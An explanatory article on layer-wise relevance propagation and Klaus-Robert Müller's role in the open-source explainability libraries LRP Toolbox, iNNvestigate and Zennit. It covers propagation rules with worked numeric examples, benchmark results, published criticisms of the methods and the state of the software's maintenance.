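# Klaus-Robert Müller and open explainability software: iNNvestigate and Zennit

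## Relevance propagation and Müller's case for shared code

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a neural network. It takes the network's score for one input, such as a photograph, and passes it backwards through the layers until every pixel has a share of it. Klaus-Robert Müller, who leads the machine learning group at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin), introduced LRP in 2015 with five colleagues. He also co-authored the papers behind three open-source packages that apply it: the LRP Toolbox (2016), iNNvestigate (2019) and Zennit, whose paper appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in January 2026.

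Müller's interest in published code predates LRP. In 2007 he and fifteen other researchers wrote a position paper urging their field to release its software. The later packages address much of what they complained about, above all the labour of rebuilding other people's methods from a printed description.

### How LRP divides up a prediction

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, or neurons, each of which adds up weighted signals from the layer below. A large network has millions of weights, and reading them does not explain why it classified a particular picture as "horse". Attribution methods score each input feature by how much it contributed to one prediction. For images, the scores are usually shown as a heatmap, with colours laid over the picture. The Heinrich Hertz Institute, part of the German research organisation Fraunhofer, developed one such method,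 layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), with TU Berlin. In a 2019 press release, Fraunhofer gave a medical example in which a network classifies tissue in an image as malignant or benign, and LRP scores each pixel's influence on the result.

Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence), sort the methods for computing such scores into four families. Perturbation methods alter the input and measure how the output changes. Sensitivity methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Surrogate methods fit a simpler model around the input. Decomposition methods, including LRP, split up the output score itself. Müller worked on sensitivity before he turned to decomposition. In a 2010 paper, he, David Baehrens and others explained classifiers through partial derivatives.

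LRP's governing idea is conservation. As Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *The LRP Toolbox for Artificial Neural Networks*, write it, the relevance R in one layer must add up to the relevance in the layer above:

Σᵢ Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = Σⱼ Rⱼ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾, and therefore Σᵢ Rᵢ⁽¹⁾ = f(x)

Here l is the layer index, layer 1 is the input, and f(x) is the score being explained. Pixels with positive relevance count as evidence for the chosen class, and pixels with negative relevance count as evidence against it.

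Conservation does not settle who gets what, since a sum can be divided in endless ways. A propagation rule makes that choice. Suppose neuron k receives activations aⱼ through weights wⱼₖ, and call their weighted sum zₖ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ, plus a constant (the bias) if the neuron has one. The plainest rule, LRP-0, pays each lower neuron in proportion to its contribution to that sum:

LRP-0: Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ

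The second basic rule, LRP-epsilon, adds a constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as zₖ so that the denominator always moves away from zero:

LRP-epsilon: Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε)) · Rₖ

One neuron is enough to see the difference. Let its inputs have activations 1 and 2 and weights 3 and −1, with no bias, and let the neuron hold relevance 1. The contributions are 3 and −2, so z = 1. LRP-0 gives the inputs 3 and −2, which add up to the original 1. With ε = 1 the denominator becomes 2 and the inputs get 1.5 and −1, a total of 0.5. The ε term has absorbed half the relevance, and no input receives it. (The gradient of the same sum is 3 and −1, just the weights; that the second input had an activation of 2 plays no part in it.)

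This loss is worth accepting when contributions nearly cancel. If the second weight is changed to −1.4, the contributions become 3 and −2.8, with z = 0.2. LRP-0 then assigns relevances of 15 and −14. They still sum to 1, but a heatmap would show two strong patches of opposite sign even though the neuron barely responded. With ε = 1, the relevances shrink to 2.5 and about −2.3. LRP-0 therefore conserves relevance exactly in a network without biases, while LRP-epsilon gives up some conservation for more stable values. Later rules, which Zennit lets a user assign layer by layer, make other trade-offs.

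Repeating the step from the output down to the pixels produces the heatmap. TU Berlin's *Tutorial* (2016) shows how to program this, following an overview paper by Grégoire Montavon, Müller and three others. The formulas are short, but real networks combine many kinds of layer in branching arrangements. *iNNvestigate Neural Networks!* (Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes handling that structure as complex and error-prone. Anyone who wants to use LRP, or compare it fairly with another method, therefore has good reason to use tested code written by someone else.

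### The argument of 2007

In 2007 such code was scarce for most methods. In *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning*, Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues (2007) compared their field with bioinformatics, where open software had become the basis for further research, and found that few machine learning authors released their code. They cite a survey of authors in the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR), the free online journal that published their paper. About a third said the system they had described was unavailable.

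Without shared code, results are harder to replicate. Learning algorithms often have settings that take long experience to adjust, and papers seldom record all of them or every step in preparing the data. The paper gives a then-recent example from the same journal, in which one group reported that it could not reproduce another's results and the other group blamed a difference in operating systems. Open code would also let outsiders see whether a program beats its rivals because of a better idea or because someone tuned a few functions for a particular machine. The paper cites a 1998 book on such undocumented tricks, edited by Müller and Genevieve Orr.

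Without shared code, researchers also waste effort. Re-implementing a complex method can take months, so work on it stays with the few groups that already have an implementation. Newcomers must write their own or leave the method out of their comparisons. Improvements also fail to accumulate. For kernel methods, then a leading family of algorithms, the authors list ten accepted refinements and know of no publication that had tested more than three of them together. Several of the ten may have solved the same problem and would add nothing to one another, but nobody could find out without a common codebase. This is a better argument than the general praise of openness around it, because it identifies a question that researchers working separately could hardly answer.

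The paper acknowledges that hard evidence comparing open and proprietary software is extremely difficult to obtain, and it bases its preference for open software on moral, ethical and social grounds. It also draws a historical parallel, arguing that open publication during the Enlightenment sped up science and prepared the growth of the Industrial Revolution, but this is weak evidence for a policy on research code.

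They thought few people shared software, despite the benefit to the whole field, mainly because doing so went unrewarded. A released program needs continuing repairs and documentation, while research institutions tend to measure success in citations. One well-known classification method had 766 citations on Google Scholar, but the program that supported it, released without a peer-reviewed article, had 78. In bioinformatics, by contrast, the published description of one version of BLAST, a program widely used in that field, had 20,540.

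Other obstacles to sharing code were less respectable. Some researchers did not regard software as science, and some wrote poor code and preferred not to show it. Vagueness could even help a paper get through review. An author who restarts a failed run with a new random seed, perhaps without much thought, has little to gain from publishing the script. Reviewers who have passed similar papers without code also tend to pass the next one.

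The paper also gives advice on licences, partly to dispel the belief that open code rules out commercial use. The BSD licence lets a company build the code into a closed product if it gives credit. Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), anyone who distributes an extended version must also release the source of the extension. The Lesser GPL falls between the two. An owner can also offer a program to the public under the GPL while selling a closed version. Two points in this advice are relevant to LRP. A licence that limits a program to academic or non-commercial use is not an open source licence. The BSD licence, unlike the Apache licence, also contains no explicit grant of patent rights. This matters because a patent covers LRP, and both the LRP Toolbox and iNNvestigate were released under a BSD licence.

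As a remedy, the sixteen authors proposed that JMLR review software much as it reviewed papers. A researcher would submit source code under a recognised open licence, with a description of up to four pages. Referees would look at the design, the documentation and the comparison with earlier implementations. The method could be old, since the journal would be rewarding the work of making it usable by others. Those users could then cite the short article.

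### What JMLR made of the proposal

The journal took up the idea the same year. According to JMLR's history, Cheng Soon Ong, Mikio Braun and Sören Sonnenburg proposed the new section, which opened with the position paper. The plan had grown out of a 2006 workshop at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Fernando Pereira, another of the sixteen, argued there that software needs academic recognition and citation because resources follow them, as he recalled in a blog post, Earning My Turns' *Open Source ML Software Track in JMLR* (2007).

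The track grew slowly at first. In *Machine Learning Open Source Software and Benchmark Repository*, Braun (2010) counted about 20 published projects after three years, compared with 272 on mloss.org, an open directory he ran with Ong and Sonnenburg. The track's list of papers, JMLR's *Machine Learning Open Source Software*, now has well over 200 entries, including scikit-learn (2011), a general machine learning library for Python, and iNNvestigate (2019). Müller also co-authored an earlier entry, on the Stationary Subspace Analysis Toolbox (2011).

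JMLR's *Machine Learning Open Source Software* track has also raised its requirements. Its current submission page asks for evidence of an active user community and expects automated tests to cover close to 100% of the code. These requirements favour durable software, but they must deter some of the small research groups whose unpublished programs were a concern in the 2007 paper. Even with the track in place, *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) still lists missing code and data among the obstacles to reproducing published results.

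### The LRP Toolbox

JMLR published a five-page article on the LRP Toolbox in June 2016, but it is not on the software track's list. The editor, Geoff Holmes, had also been one of the sixteen. Lapuschkin and colleagues offered the toolbox to people who already had a trained network. The user supplies the model and an input, and the program returns relevance scores and a heatmap. They stressed that a laboratory could use it to explain networks from finished projects.

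The package contains LRP in three forms, because no single one suited every user. The first is an extension of Caffe, a C++ neural network framework. Caffe came with a large collection of pretrained models, and the extension ran on several well-known image classifiers, including GoogLeNet, without further work. A user lists image files in a text file, with the number of the class to explain beside each one, and gets heatmaps back.

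But many scientists did not program in C++, and because LRP is a principle that allows many rules, they would want to change the code and try variants. So Lapuschkin and colleagues supplied stand-alone versions in Python and Matlab, which many undergraduate courses already taught. These were written mainly to be readable and handled fully connected networks, in which every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer. They also needed fewer external libraries, which helped on university computers where users could not install software freely. The C++, Python and Matlab versions all came under the two-clause BSD licence.

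Anders and colleagues report that nobody actively maintains the toolbox any longer. Caffe reached end of life in 2018, but the toolbox's Python and Matlab versions ran without it, so Caffe's decline cannot be the whole explanation. Those versions define networks through their own interface, so a researcher whose model was in TensorFlow or PyTorch, the frameworks that replaced Caffe, would first have had to translate it.

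### What Müller contributed

Müller's part in the method is clear because he co-authored the 2015 paper, but his part in the software is harder to establish. He is an author of all three toolbox papers. Lapuschkin and colleagues list him and Wojciech Samek of the Heinrich Hertz Institute as corresponding authors, and Alber and colleagues list him as one of five. Corresponding authors answer for a paper, but they didn't necessarily write the program. On the 2026 paper he is fourth of five authors, after Christopher Anders, David Neumann and Samek.

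The *innvestigate* entry in the software index Ecosyste.ms lists 950 commits (saved sets of changes to the code) to iNNvestigate by 20 contributors. Maximilian Alber made 367 of them, Sebastian Lapuschkin 218 and Adrian Hill 216, together about 84% of the total. Müller is not among the 20. Commit counts are crude, since one commit may correct a spelling mistake and the next add a whole method, and they don't measure supervision or mathematics worked out elsewhere. They are still good evidence that others programmed the library. Müller's influence does show in the author list of the 2019 paper, where seven of his nine co-authors gave his own group at TU Berlin as their address.

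The same caution applies to the 2007 paper. According to a note on its first page, Sonnenburg, Braun and Ong contributed equally as first authors; Müller was one of thirteen others. The paper remains his clearest public statement on open software. In the 2019 Fraunhofer release, Samek refers to "our open-source software", while Müller explains that researchers use LRP to "measure the influence of every input variable in the overall prediction".

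## iNNvestigate: one interface for comparing attribution methods

The LRP Toolbox implemented a single method. By 2019 researchers had published many others, which often produced different heatmaps for the same prediction. Alber and colleagues saw no theoretical basis for choosing among them, so researchers had to choose by experiment. But few of the methods had a reference implementation (a standard version of the code), so anyone who wanted to compare them first had to program most of them. iNNvestigate provided nine methods, including LRP, through one interface.

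### From a network to a heatmap

The user passes a neural network trained in Keras, a Python library for building such networks, and the name of a method to `create_analyzer`, which returns an analyzer. For the few methods that need training data, the user then calls `fit`. Calling `analyze` on an image returns the scores. To try another method, the user changes the method name passed to `create_analyzer`.

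By default, the analyzer works back from the output neuron with the largest activation. The user can select a different neuron, for instance to see which parts of the input supported a class that the network did not predict.

The methods share most of their code behind the interface. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (Alber, 2019) explains why this is possible. Some methods only run the network repeatedly on altered inputs, which makes them easy to program but slow. In Alber's examples, Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, takes 32 evaluations. LIME, which fits a simple model to randomly altered copies of the image, takes 1,000. Occlusion, which covers a 224-by-224-pixel image one patch at a time, takes 3,136 with patches four pixels wide. Propagation methods such as LRP avoid this repetition, but the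 program needs access to the network's structure so that it can step back through it layer by layer.

That stepping is the hard part to write, and it hardly differs between propagation methods, so iNNvestigate supplies it once. By default, the library passes back the ordinary gradient, and someone adding a method writes only what differs and specifies which layers it applies to. For example, many networks contain ReLU units, which let positive values through and turn negative ones into zero. Guided Backprop applies the same cut-off a second time, to the values travelling backwards, and this takes a two-line function in Alber's code.

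LRP fits the same mould, because its rules can be rearranged around a gradient. LRP-0 becomes:

Rⱼ = aⱼ · Σₖ wⱼₖ · (Rₖ / zₖ)

The program divides each neuron's relevance by its weighted sum, passes the result to the framework's gradient routine, and multiplies the output by the activations. For the neuron with activations 1 and 2, weights 3 and −1, and relevance 1, the division gives 1, the gradient routine returns 3 and −1, and the multiplication gives 3 and −2, as before. Since Keras can already compute the gradient of every standard layer, developers don't have to write LRP separately for one-, two- and three-dimensional convolutions.

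SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the input, computes the gradient for each and averages the results. Alber and colleagues wrote the noise and averaging steps as a wrapper that users can put around any analyzer. The same code therefore produces SmoothGrad when wrapped around the gradient and a smoothed LRP when wrapped around LRP.

### The methods on offer

The library's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, groups the methods by what they estimate. The gradient and SmoothGrad show how sensitive the function's output is to each pixel. DeConvNet, Guided Backprop and PatternNet are designed to recover the input signal that activated the output neuron. Input × gradient, Integrated Gradients, Deep Taylor decomposition and LRP divide the output score among the pixels.

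LRP comes with several rules. Besides LRP-0 (which the library calls LRP-Z) and LRP-epsilon, there is a family called alpha-beta, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. Its most common member, alpha1-beta0, ignores the negative ones:

LRP-alpha1-beta0: Rⱼ = Σₖ ((aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σᵢ(aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺) · Rₖ

The plus sign means that any negative product counts as zero. If a neuron's inputs contribute 3 and −2, the first input receives all the relevance. In networks with ReLU units, Deep Taylor decomposition leads to the same formula from a different starting point. Much of the later debate about LRP concerns this rule.

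Pieter-Jan Kindermans, Müller and five colleagues introduced PatternNet and PatternAttribution in 2018, and iNNvestigate contained their first reference implementation. Both methods start from the observation that a network's weights not only pick up the signal but also cancel whatever obscures it. Suppose one microphone records a voice plus a hum, and another records only the hum. To isolate the voice, a model subtracts the second recording from the first, with weights 1 and −1. A heatmap of the weights would mark both microphones as equally important, though the second recorded none of the voice.

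PatternNet estimates the direction in which the input varies together with a neuron's output. It uses the covariance between the two over the training data, so it needs the `fit` step. This direction, called the pattern, is 1 for the first recording and 0 for the second in the microphone example. PatternNet passes the patterns back through the layers in place of the weights, and PatternAttribution passes back the product of pattern and weight. Alber and colleagues could fit the patterns on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, in under an hour on one graphics processor.

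However, the model does use the second microphone, and its output would be worse without it. A score of zero correctly reflects that the voice is not in that microphone's signal, but misses the model's dependence on it. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the user wants to locate the voice or find out which inputs the model depends on, and using the library does not settle that.

The paper's comparison figure shows how much the methods' results differ. Its columns are ten methods, and its rows are four well-known image classifiers that all recognise the same photograph as a baseball, with probabilities from 0.44 for ResNet50 to 0.94 for NASNet. Some cells are blank because the method does not support that network's architecture. The figure does not score or rank the methods.

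Because the methods rest on different assumptions and serve different aims, Alber and colleagues wrote "analyzing" throughout instead of "explaining" or "interpreting", and left interpretation to the user. This is candid, but the user then has up to ten pictures and a strong temptation to pick the one that looks most sensible.

### Perturbation analysis

For a less subjective comparison, the library includes perturbation analysis, or pixel flipping, a test that Wojciech Samek, Müller and colleagues published in 2017. It measures faithfulness, which is how well the attribution scores reflect what the network used. The program computes a heatmap, divides the image into small regions and ranks them by their attribution scores. It overwrites the highest-ranked region with uninformative values, runs the network again and records the network's score for the original class. It then repeats this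 down the ranking, leaving the earlier regions overwritten. Averaged over many images, the recorded scores form a falling curve. A faster fall means the heatmap better identified the regions that affected the network's output. iNNvestigate also has an "analyzer" that returns random noise, which can serve as a baseline.

The test has two weaknesses. An image with patches missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop just because the image is unusual. The test also can only rank methods against each other. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes, 2021) points out that even the top-ranked method may fall well short of the steepest possible drop without anyone knowing.

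### Benchmarks with a known answer

Mamalakis and colleagues avoided this difficulty by creating a task with a known correct answer. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points. They defined a separate piecewise linear function for each grid point and summed the 458 values to get the target, so each point's contribution was known exactly. A fully connected network trained on 900,000 of the maps explained 99% of the variation in the target for the rest, compared with 65% for a linear regression. The network had evidently learned the function, so its heatmaps should match the known contributions.

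Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, repeated the exercise with a convolutional network, the usual type for images, in which each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the layer below. The network classified pictures containing circular and square frames by which shape covered more pixels. After training on 450,000 pictures, it was right more than 99% of the time. For the answer "squares", each pixel of a square counts in favour and each pixel of a circle counts against.

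iNNvestigate includes most of the methods in the two studies, but the results concern the methods, not any one library's code. The table gives the correlation between the heatmap and the known answer. The values for the first network are averages over 100,000 test maps, and those for the second come from example pictures.

| Method | Fully connected network (2021) | Convolutional network (2022) |
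|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP-0 | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP-alpha1-beta0 | lower than LRP-0 | 0.1–0.2 |
| LRP-0 in fully connected layers, alpha1-beta0 in convolutional layers | not tested | 0.8–0.9 |
| The same mixture, with relevance spread evenly in the lowest layers | not tested | about 0.7 |
| PatternAttribution | not tested | about 0.4 |

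LRP therefore ranked both first and last on the convolutional network, depending on the rule. On a larger set of pictures, the mixture of rules still ranked first and alpha1-beta0 still ranked last. The LRP-0 result is less impressive than it looks because, in a network with ReLU units, LRP-0 gives exactly the same result as input × gradient, which takes two lines of code. LRP's added complexity is worthwhile only when it does something the gradient cannot, as the mixture does.

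The mixture works because its two rules fail in different ways. In deep networks, gradients become erratic from pixel to pixel, and this noise carries over into LRP-0 heatmaps. Alpha1-beta0 gives smooth heatmaps but does not distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. All its fractions are positive, so every pixel gets the same sign as the output score. On the frames, it marked both circles and squares as evidence for whichever shape had won.

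Mamalakis and colleagues also tested the methods using a procedure that Kindermans, Alber and others had devised in 2017. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer to compensate, so the network's predictions did not change. The frames now had the value 0 and the background −1. The heatmaps from every LRP rule except the one with even spreading changed drastically, leaving the bodies of the frames blank. These rules multiply by the input value, so an input of zero receives no relevance. Converting Kelvin to Celsius is the same kind of shift, so a climate scientist could change the explanation by changing the units.

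In both benchmarks, the known answer comes from how the task is defined, but a network may reach the right result another way, for instance by using the corners and edges of the frames. High accuracy makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Other benchmarks have also given different results. *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (2023) compared thirteen methods on three image datasets with known explanations and found that backpropagation methods other than LRP did best. Because the choice of rule mattered so much in the frames experiment, neither result can be generalized to LRP as a whole.

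Eitel and colleagues measured repeatability instead. They trained ten networks on the same data to detect Alzheimer's disease and compared the heatmaps from five methods. According to *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*, LRP and Guided Backprop varied least from one network to the next. Low variation doesn't show that a method explains the networks well, because a method that only traced the outlines of the brain would vary even less.

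### Do the heatmaps depend on the whole network?

Critics have argued that some of these methods do something close to that. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the output and working back toward the input. A randomized network no longer makes sensible predictions, so a heatmap that explains its predictions should change, but the Guided Backprop heatmaps hardly did.

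Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, extended the criticism to the alpha-beta rules of LRP, Deep Taylor decomposition and PatternAttribution, and gave a mathematical reason. A small example illustrates it for alpha1-beta0. Each layer has two neurons, and the rule sends 60% of a neuron's relevance straight down and 40% across. If all the relevance starts on the left, it is split 60 to 40 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two, and 50.4 to 49.6 after three. If it all starts on the right, the split after three layers is 49.6 to 50.4, which is almost the same. Real networks have dozens of layers, and the last few decide between "cat" and "dog", so that difference can fade before the relevance reaches the input.

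LRP-0 does not average differences away like this, because its shares can be negative or greater than one. Suppose each neuron sends 3 times its relevance straight down and −2 times across. After two layers, a relevance of 1 that starts on the left becomes 13 on the left and −12 on the right, and one that starts on the right becomes −12 and 13, so the difference between them grows. The same property makes LRP-0 noisy, so there is a trade-off between smoothness and sensitivity to the later layers. The mixture of rules falls in between because it uses alpha1-beta0 in the convolutional layers, but relevance enters them with both signs.

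One result from the frames experiment fits the criticism. Alpha1-beta0 had marked all the frames as positive when explaining the winning shape, and it marked them all as negative when Mamalakis and colleagues asked why the network had rejected the losing shape.

Alexander Binder, Müller and colleagues replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), which criticises the randomisation test regardless of the method or rule being tested. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact, and a channel with large activations there will probably still contribute strongly to the output, even through random weights. A correct explanation should therefore stay partly the same. They also showed that uninformative, noisy heatmaps easily score well, since noise always looks different from the original. The test also ranked methods differently from faithfulness measures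 such as perturbation analysis.

These are good reasons not to choose a method by the randomisation test alone. They do less to answer Sixt and colleagues, whose argument about alpha1-beta0 follows from the formula and does not depend on the test. Binder and Müller also have a stake as co-inventors of LRP. The most defensible reading is that alpha1-beta0, applied throughout a deep network, can show which parts of an image the network responded to but is a poor guide to why it preferred one class to another. Researchers have meanwhile tried to improve the test, and Anders and colleagues list such work among the uses of their software, Zennit.

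### The library today

iNNvestigate has aged along with its framework. Version 2.0.0 moved it to TensorFlow 2, the second generation of the Google framework on which Keras ran. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of innvestigate* credits the changes to Adrian Hill. The move was incomplete. TensorFlow 2 normally carries out each operation at once ("eager execution"), whereas iNNvestigate needs the older arrangement, in which the program lays out the whole computation before running it. Users must therefore switch eager execution off, as iNNvestigate's package page warns, and this can break other code in the same program.

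iNNvestigate's README also marks PatternNet as unavailable in version 2.0, and the change log shows that version 2.0.1 removed leftover `fit` code from both PatternNet and PatternAttribution. The 2019 paper presented the first reference implementation of these two methods, and using it now requires version 1 and an old version of TensorFlow. The comparison table that Anders and colleagues published in 2026 still lists PatternAttribution under iNNvestigate.

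Later releases mostly kept pace with new versions of TensorFlow, up to 2.14. The last release, 2.1.2, appeared in October 2023, and no other had followed more than two years later. According to Ecosyste.ms, the repository's last update was in April 2025, and an automated check that August found no commits or issue activity in the preceding 90 days. Sixty-one issues were open. The owner has not formally closed the project, and it still installs and runs with the TensorFlow versions it supports.

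Its design also limits what researchers can do with LRP. Choosing among the supplied rules is easy enough, and Alber shows how to use LRP-epsilon for fully connected layers and an alpha-beta rule for convolutional ones. But Anders and colleagues say that writing new rules, or combining rules in new ways, takes significant effort, which makes the library hard to apply to new kinds of network. Three of those five critics, Samek, Müller and Lapuschkin, also co-wrote the iNNvestigate paper.

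## Zennit: a propagation rule for each layer, and analysis of whole datasets

iNNvestigate made it easy to switch between methods but hard to fit LRP to a new kind of network. Anders and colleagues built Zennit, a library for PyTorch, to make the fitting easier. They argue that LRP explains predictions well only when its propagation rules suit the layers of the network, and that few researchers use it this way because the software has been missing. Two companion programs, CoRelAy and ViRelAy, sort the heatmaps of a whole dataset and display the result.

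There is good evidence that the choice of rule matters. Early work applied a single rule to every layer, which Anders and colleagues say gave poor explanations. The best single rule also varied from network to network. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Montavon, Samek and Müller reported that, within the alpha-beta family of rules, alpha2-beta1 worked well on the CaffeNet network, while alpha1-beta0 was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. In the frames experiment, a mixture of two rules did better than either alone.

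### Rules for different layers

LRP-epsilon steadies the scores by discarding some relevance. The gamma rule instead enlarges the positive weights before it divides the relevance:

LRP-gamma: Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺)) · Rₖ

Here w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the user sets γ. The neuron from earlier has activations 1 and 2, weights 3 and −1, and relevance 1. With γ = 1, the positive weight doubles to 6 and the negative one stays at −1. The contributions become 6 and −2, which add up to 4, so the inputs get relevances of 1.5 and −0.5. The table compares this with other rules that Zennit supplies.

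| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| LRP-epsilon (ε = 1) | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| LRP-gamma (γ = 1) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Alpha2-beta1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Z-plus | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Z-plus is Zennit's name for the alpha1-beta0 rule, which ignores negative contributions. The gamma rule equals LRP-0 when γ is zero and approaches z-plus as γ grows. The flat rule divides relevance evenly, regardless of the weights and activations.

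The gamma rule improves most on LRP-0 in the cases LRP-0 handles worst. When the second weight was −1.4, LRP-0 gave relevances of 15 and −14. The gamma rule with γ = 1 gives about 1.9 and −0.9, without losing any relevance. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review that Müller co-authored, recommends the rule for the convolutional layers near the input, where gradients are noisy. It compares the rule's effect to SmoothGrad's, except that LRP needs only one backward pass.

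The layer that takes in the pixels needs its own rule because pixel values are often negative, while activations inside a ReLU network never are. Programmers usually rescale images to centre their values on zero. The box rule uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can have. It measures each pixel from whichever of the two would have contributed least to the neuron, the lowest for a positive weight and the highest for a negative one. A black pixel can therefore receive relevance for being dark, whereas LRP-0 gives no relevance to an input of zero.

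This also handles the shift that spoiled most of the LRP heatmaps in the frames experiment. If a user subtracts 1 from every pixel and from both bounds, the heatmap stays the same, because the rule depends only on the differences between the pixels and the bounds. The user still has to supply the right bounds.

### How Zennit turns a gradient into relevance

PyTorch can already pass values backwards through a network. It records each operation while the network computes its output, then works back through the record to find the gradient. Programmers can also insert their own functions, called hooks, into this process.

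Zennit places a dummy operation, which returns its input unchanged, just before each layer that has a rule. During the backward pass, a hook at the layer's output stores the value passed back from the layer above, which is already relevance if that layer also has a rule. A hook on the dummy operation then applies the layer's rule and replaces the gradient with the result, which PyTorch passes further down. The user requests an ordinary gradient from PyTorch and gets relevance scores. Removing the hooks restores normal behaviour.

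To add a new LRP rule, a user mainly has to write how it changes the layer's inputs or weights, and a shared class handles the rest. The gamma rule, for example, adds γ times the positive weights to the layer's weights.

PyTorch attaches these hooks to modules, its building blocks for layers. According to Zennit's *Getting started*, the library therefore works only on networks built strictly from modules, including their activation functions. If a programmer adds two layers' outputs with a plain plus sign, Zennit cannot attach a rule to that addition.

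The user picks a composite, which assigns rules by each layer's type, name or position, instead of assigning them one layer at a time. According to Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, `EpsilonGammaBox` uses the box rule for the first layer, the gamma rule with γ = 0.25 for the other convolutional layers, and LRP-epsilon for the fully connected layers. `EpsilonPlus` uses z-plus for convolutional layers and LRP-epsilon for fully connected ones. Since ε is only a millionth by default, `EpsilonPlus` is almost the same as the mixture that ranked first in the frames experiment. Users can also put their own assignments ahead of the built-in ones, and Zennit applies the first match.

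### One run on VGG16

Anders and colleagues demonstrate the library on VGG16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers. They use a version with batch normalisation, which rescales the output of each convolution to make training more stable.

1. The user creates `SequentialMergeBatchNorm`, a canonizer, and passes it to `EpsilonGammaBox` along with −3 and 3 as the pixel bounds.
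2. The user passes the network and the composite to `Gradient`. This is an attributor, Zennit's term for a component that runs the forward and backward passes.
3. Zennit merges the batch normalisation steps into the convolutions, then attaches the rules.
4. The user supplies an image and a list of 1,000 numbers, one for each class, with 1 for the class to explain and 0 for the others.
5. Zennit runs the network forwards, sends relevance back, and returns a score for each colour channel of each of the 224 by 224 pixels. It then removes the rules and undoes the merging.

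Relevance starts at 1 here instead of at the network's score for the class, so the results are fractions of that score. Summing them over the three colour channels gives the heatmap. The published code uses random pixels and an untrained network, so it shows only how the parts fit together. However, Zennit also includes a script that explains a trained VGG16's predictions on photographs of lighthouses.

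Replacing `Gradient` with `SmoothGrad` produces a smoothed LRP, as in iNNvestigate. Combining a composite with occlusion has no effect, since occlusion doesn't use gradients.

### Equivalent networks, different heatmaps

The merging in step 3 is necessary because of a weakness in LRP. After training, batch normalisation is a fixed calculation. It subtracts a stored mean μ, multiplies by a factor s (a learned scale divided by the stored standard deviation) and adds a constant c. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, set out how to fold this into the layer before it:

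Linear layer: z = Σⱼ wⱼaⱼ + b

Batch normalisation: y = s(z − μ) + c

Merged layer: y = Σⱼ (s·wⱼ)aⱼ + [s(b − μ) + c]

The canonizer multiplies the weights by s, replaces the bias with the expression in square brackets, and sets the batch normalisation to do nothing. These changes don't alter the network's output for any input.

Merging changes the heatmap, even though it leaves the output the same. Suppose s = 2, μ = 0.5 and c = 1, and apply batch normalisation to the example neuron, whose weighted sum is 1. The output is 2. The merged neuron has weights 6 and −2 and no bias, and also outputs 2. If the relevance at the output is 2, LRP-0 gives the merged neuron's inputs 6 and −4, which add up to 2. Without merging, Zennit has no rule for the batch normalisation layer and uses the layer's ordinary gradient, which is s. That doubles the relevance to 4, and the inputs get 12 and −8.

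A missing rule causes the problem there, but the problem also arises between ordinary linear layers. The example neuron computes 3x₁ − x₂, and for inputs of 1 and 2 z-plus assigns 1 and 0. The same calculation can be split over two layers. One hidden neuron computes 3x₁ + x₂, which is 5, another computes 2x₂, which is 4, and the output is the first minus the second. Z-plus now sends all the relevance to the first hidden neuron, and from there 0.6 goes to the first input and 0.4 to the second, although the function has not changed. LRP-0 gives 3 and −2 for both versions, but the gamma rule with γ = 1 changes from 1.5 and −0.5 to 1 and 0.

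An LRP heatmap can therefore depend on how a programmer wrote the network. The paper that introduced Integrated Gradients made independence from such details a basic requirement, and methods that use only the gradient of the whole function satisfy it. Canonizers restore consistency by convention, since these networks get the same heatmap if everyone merges adjacent linear layers. But this does not prove that the merged form gives the truer explanation. Networks can also be equivalent in ways that no simple merging would reveal.

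Pahde and colleagues tested whether merging at least improves the heatmaps. They used Zennit on four image classifiers and images from 50 ImageNet classes. With `EpsilonPlus`, the faithfulness score from a perturbation test rose from 0.36 to 0.39 on VGG-16, from 0.28 to 0.30 on EfficientNet-B0 and from 0.26 to 0.33 on DenseNet-121. On ResNet-18 it stayed at 0.30. With alpha2-beta1 in the convolutional layers, however, merging lowered EfficientNet's score from 0.29 to 0.20. Merging is thus a sensible default, though its benefit depends on the network and the rule. (Samek and Lapuschkin co-wrote both this study and the Zennit paper.)

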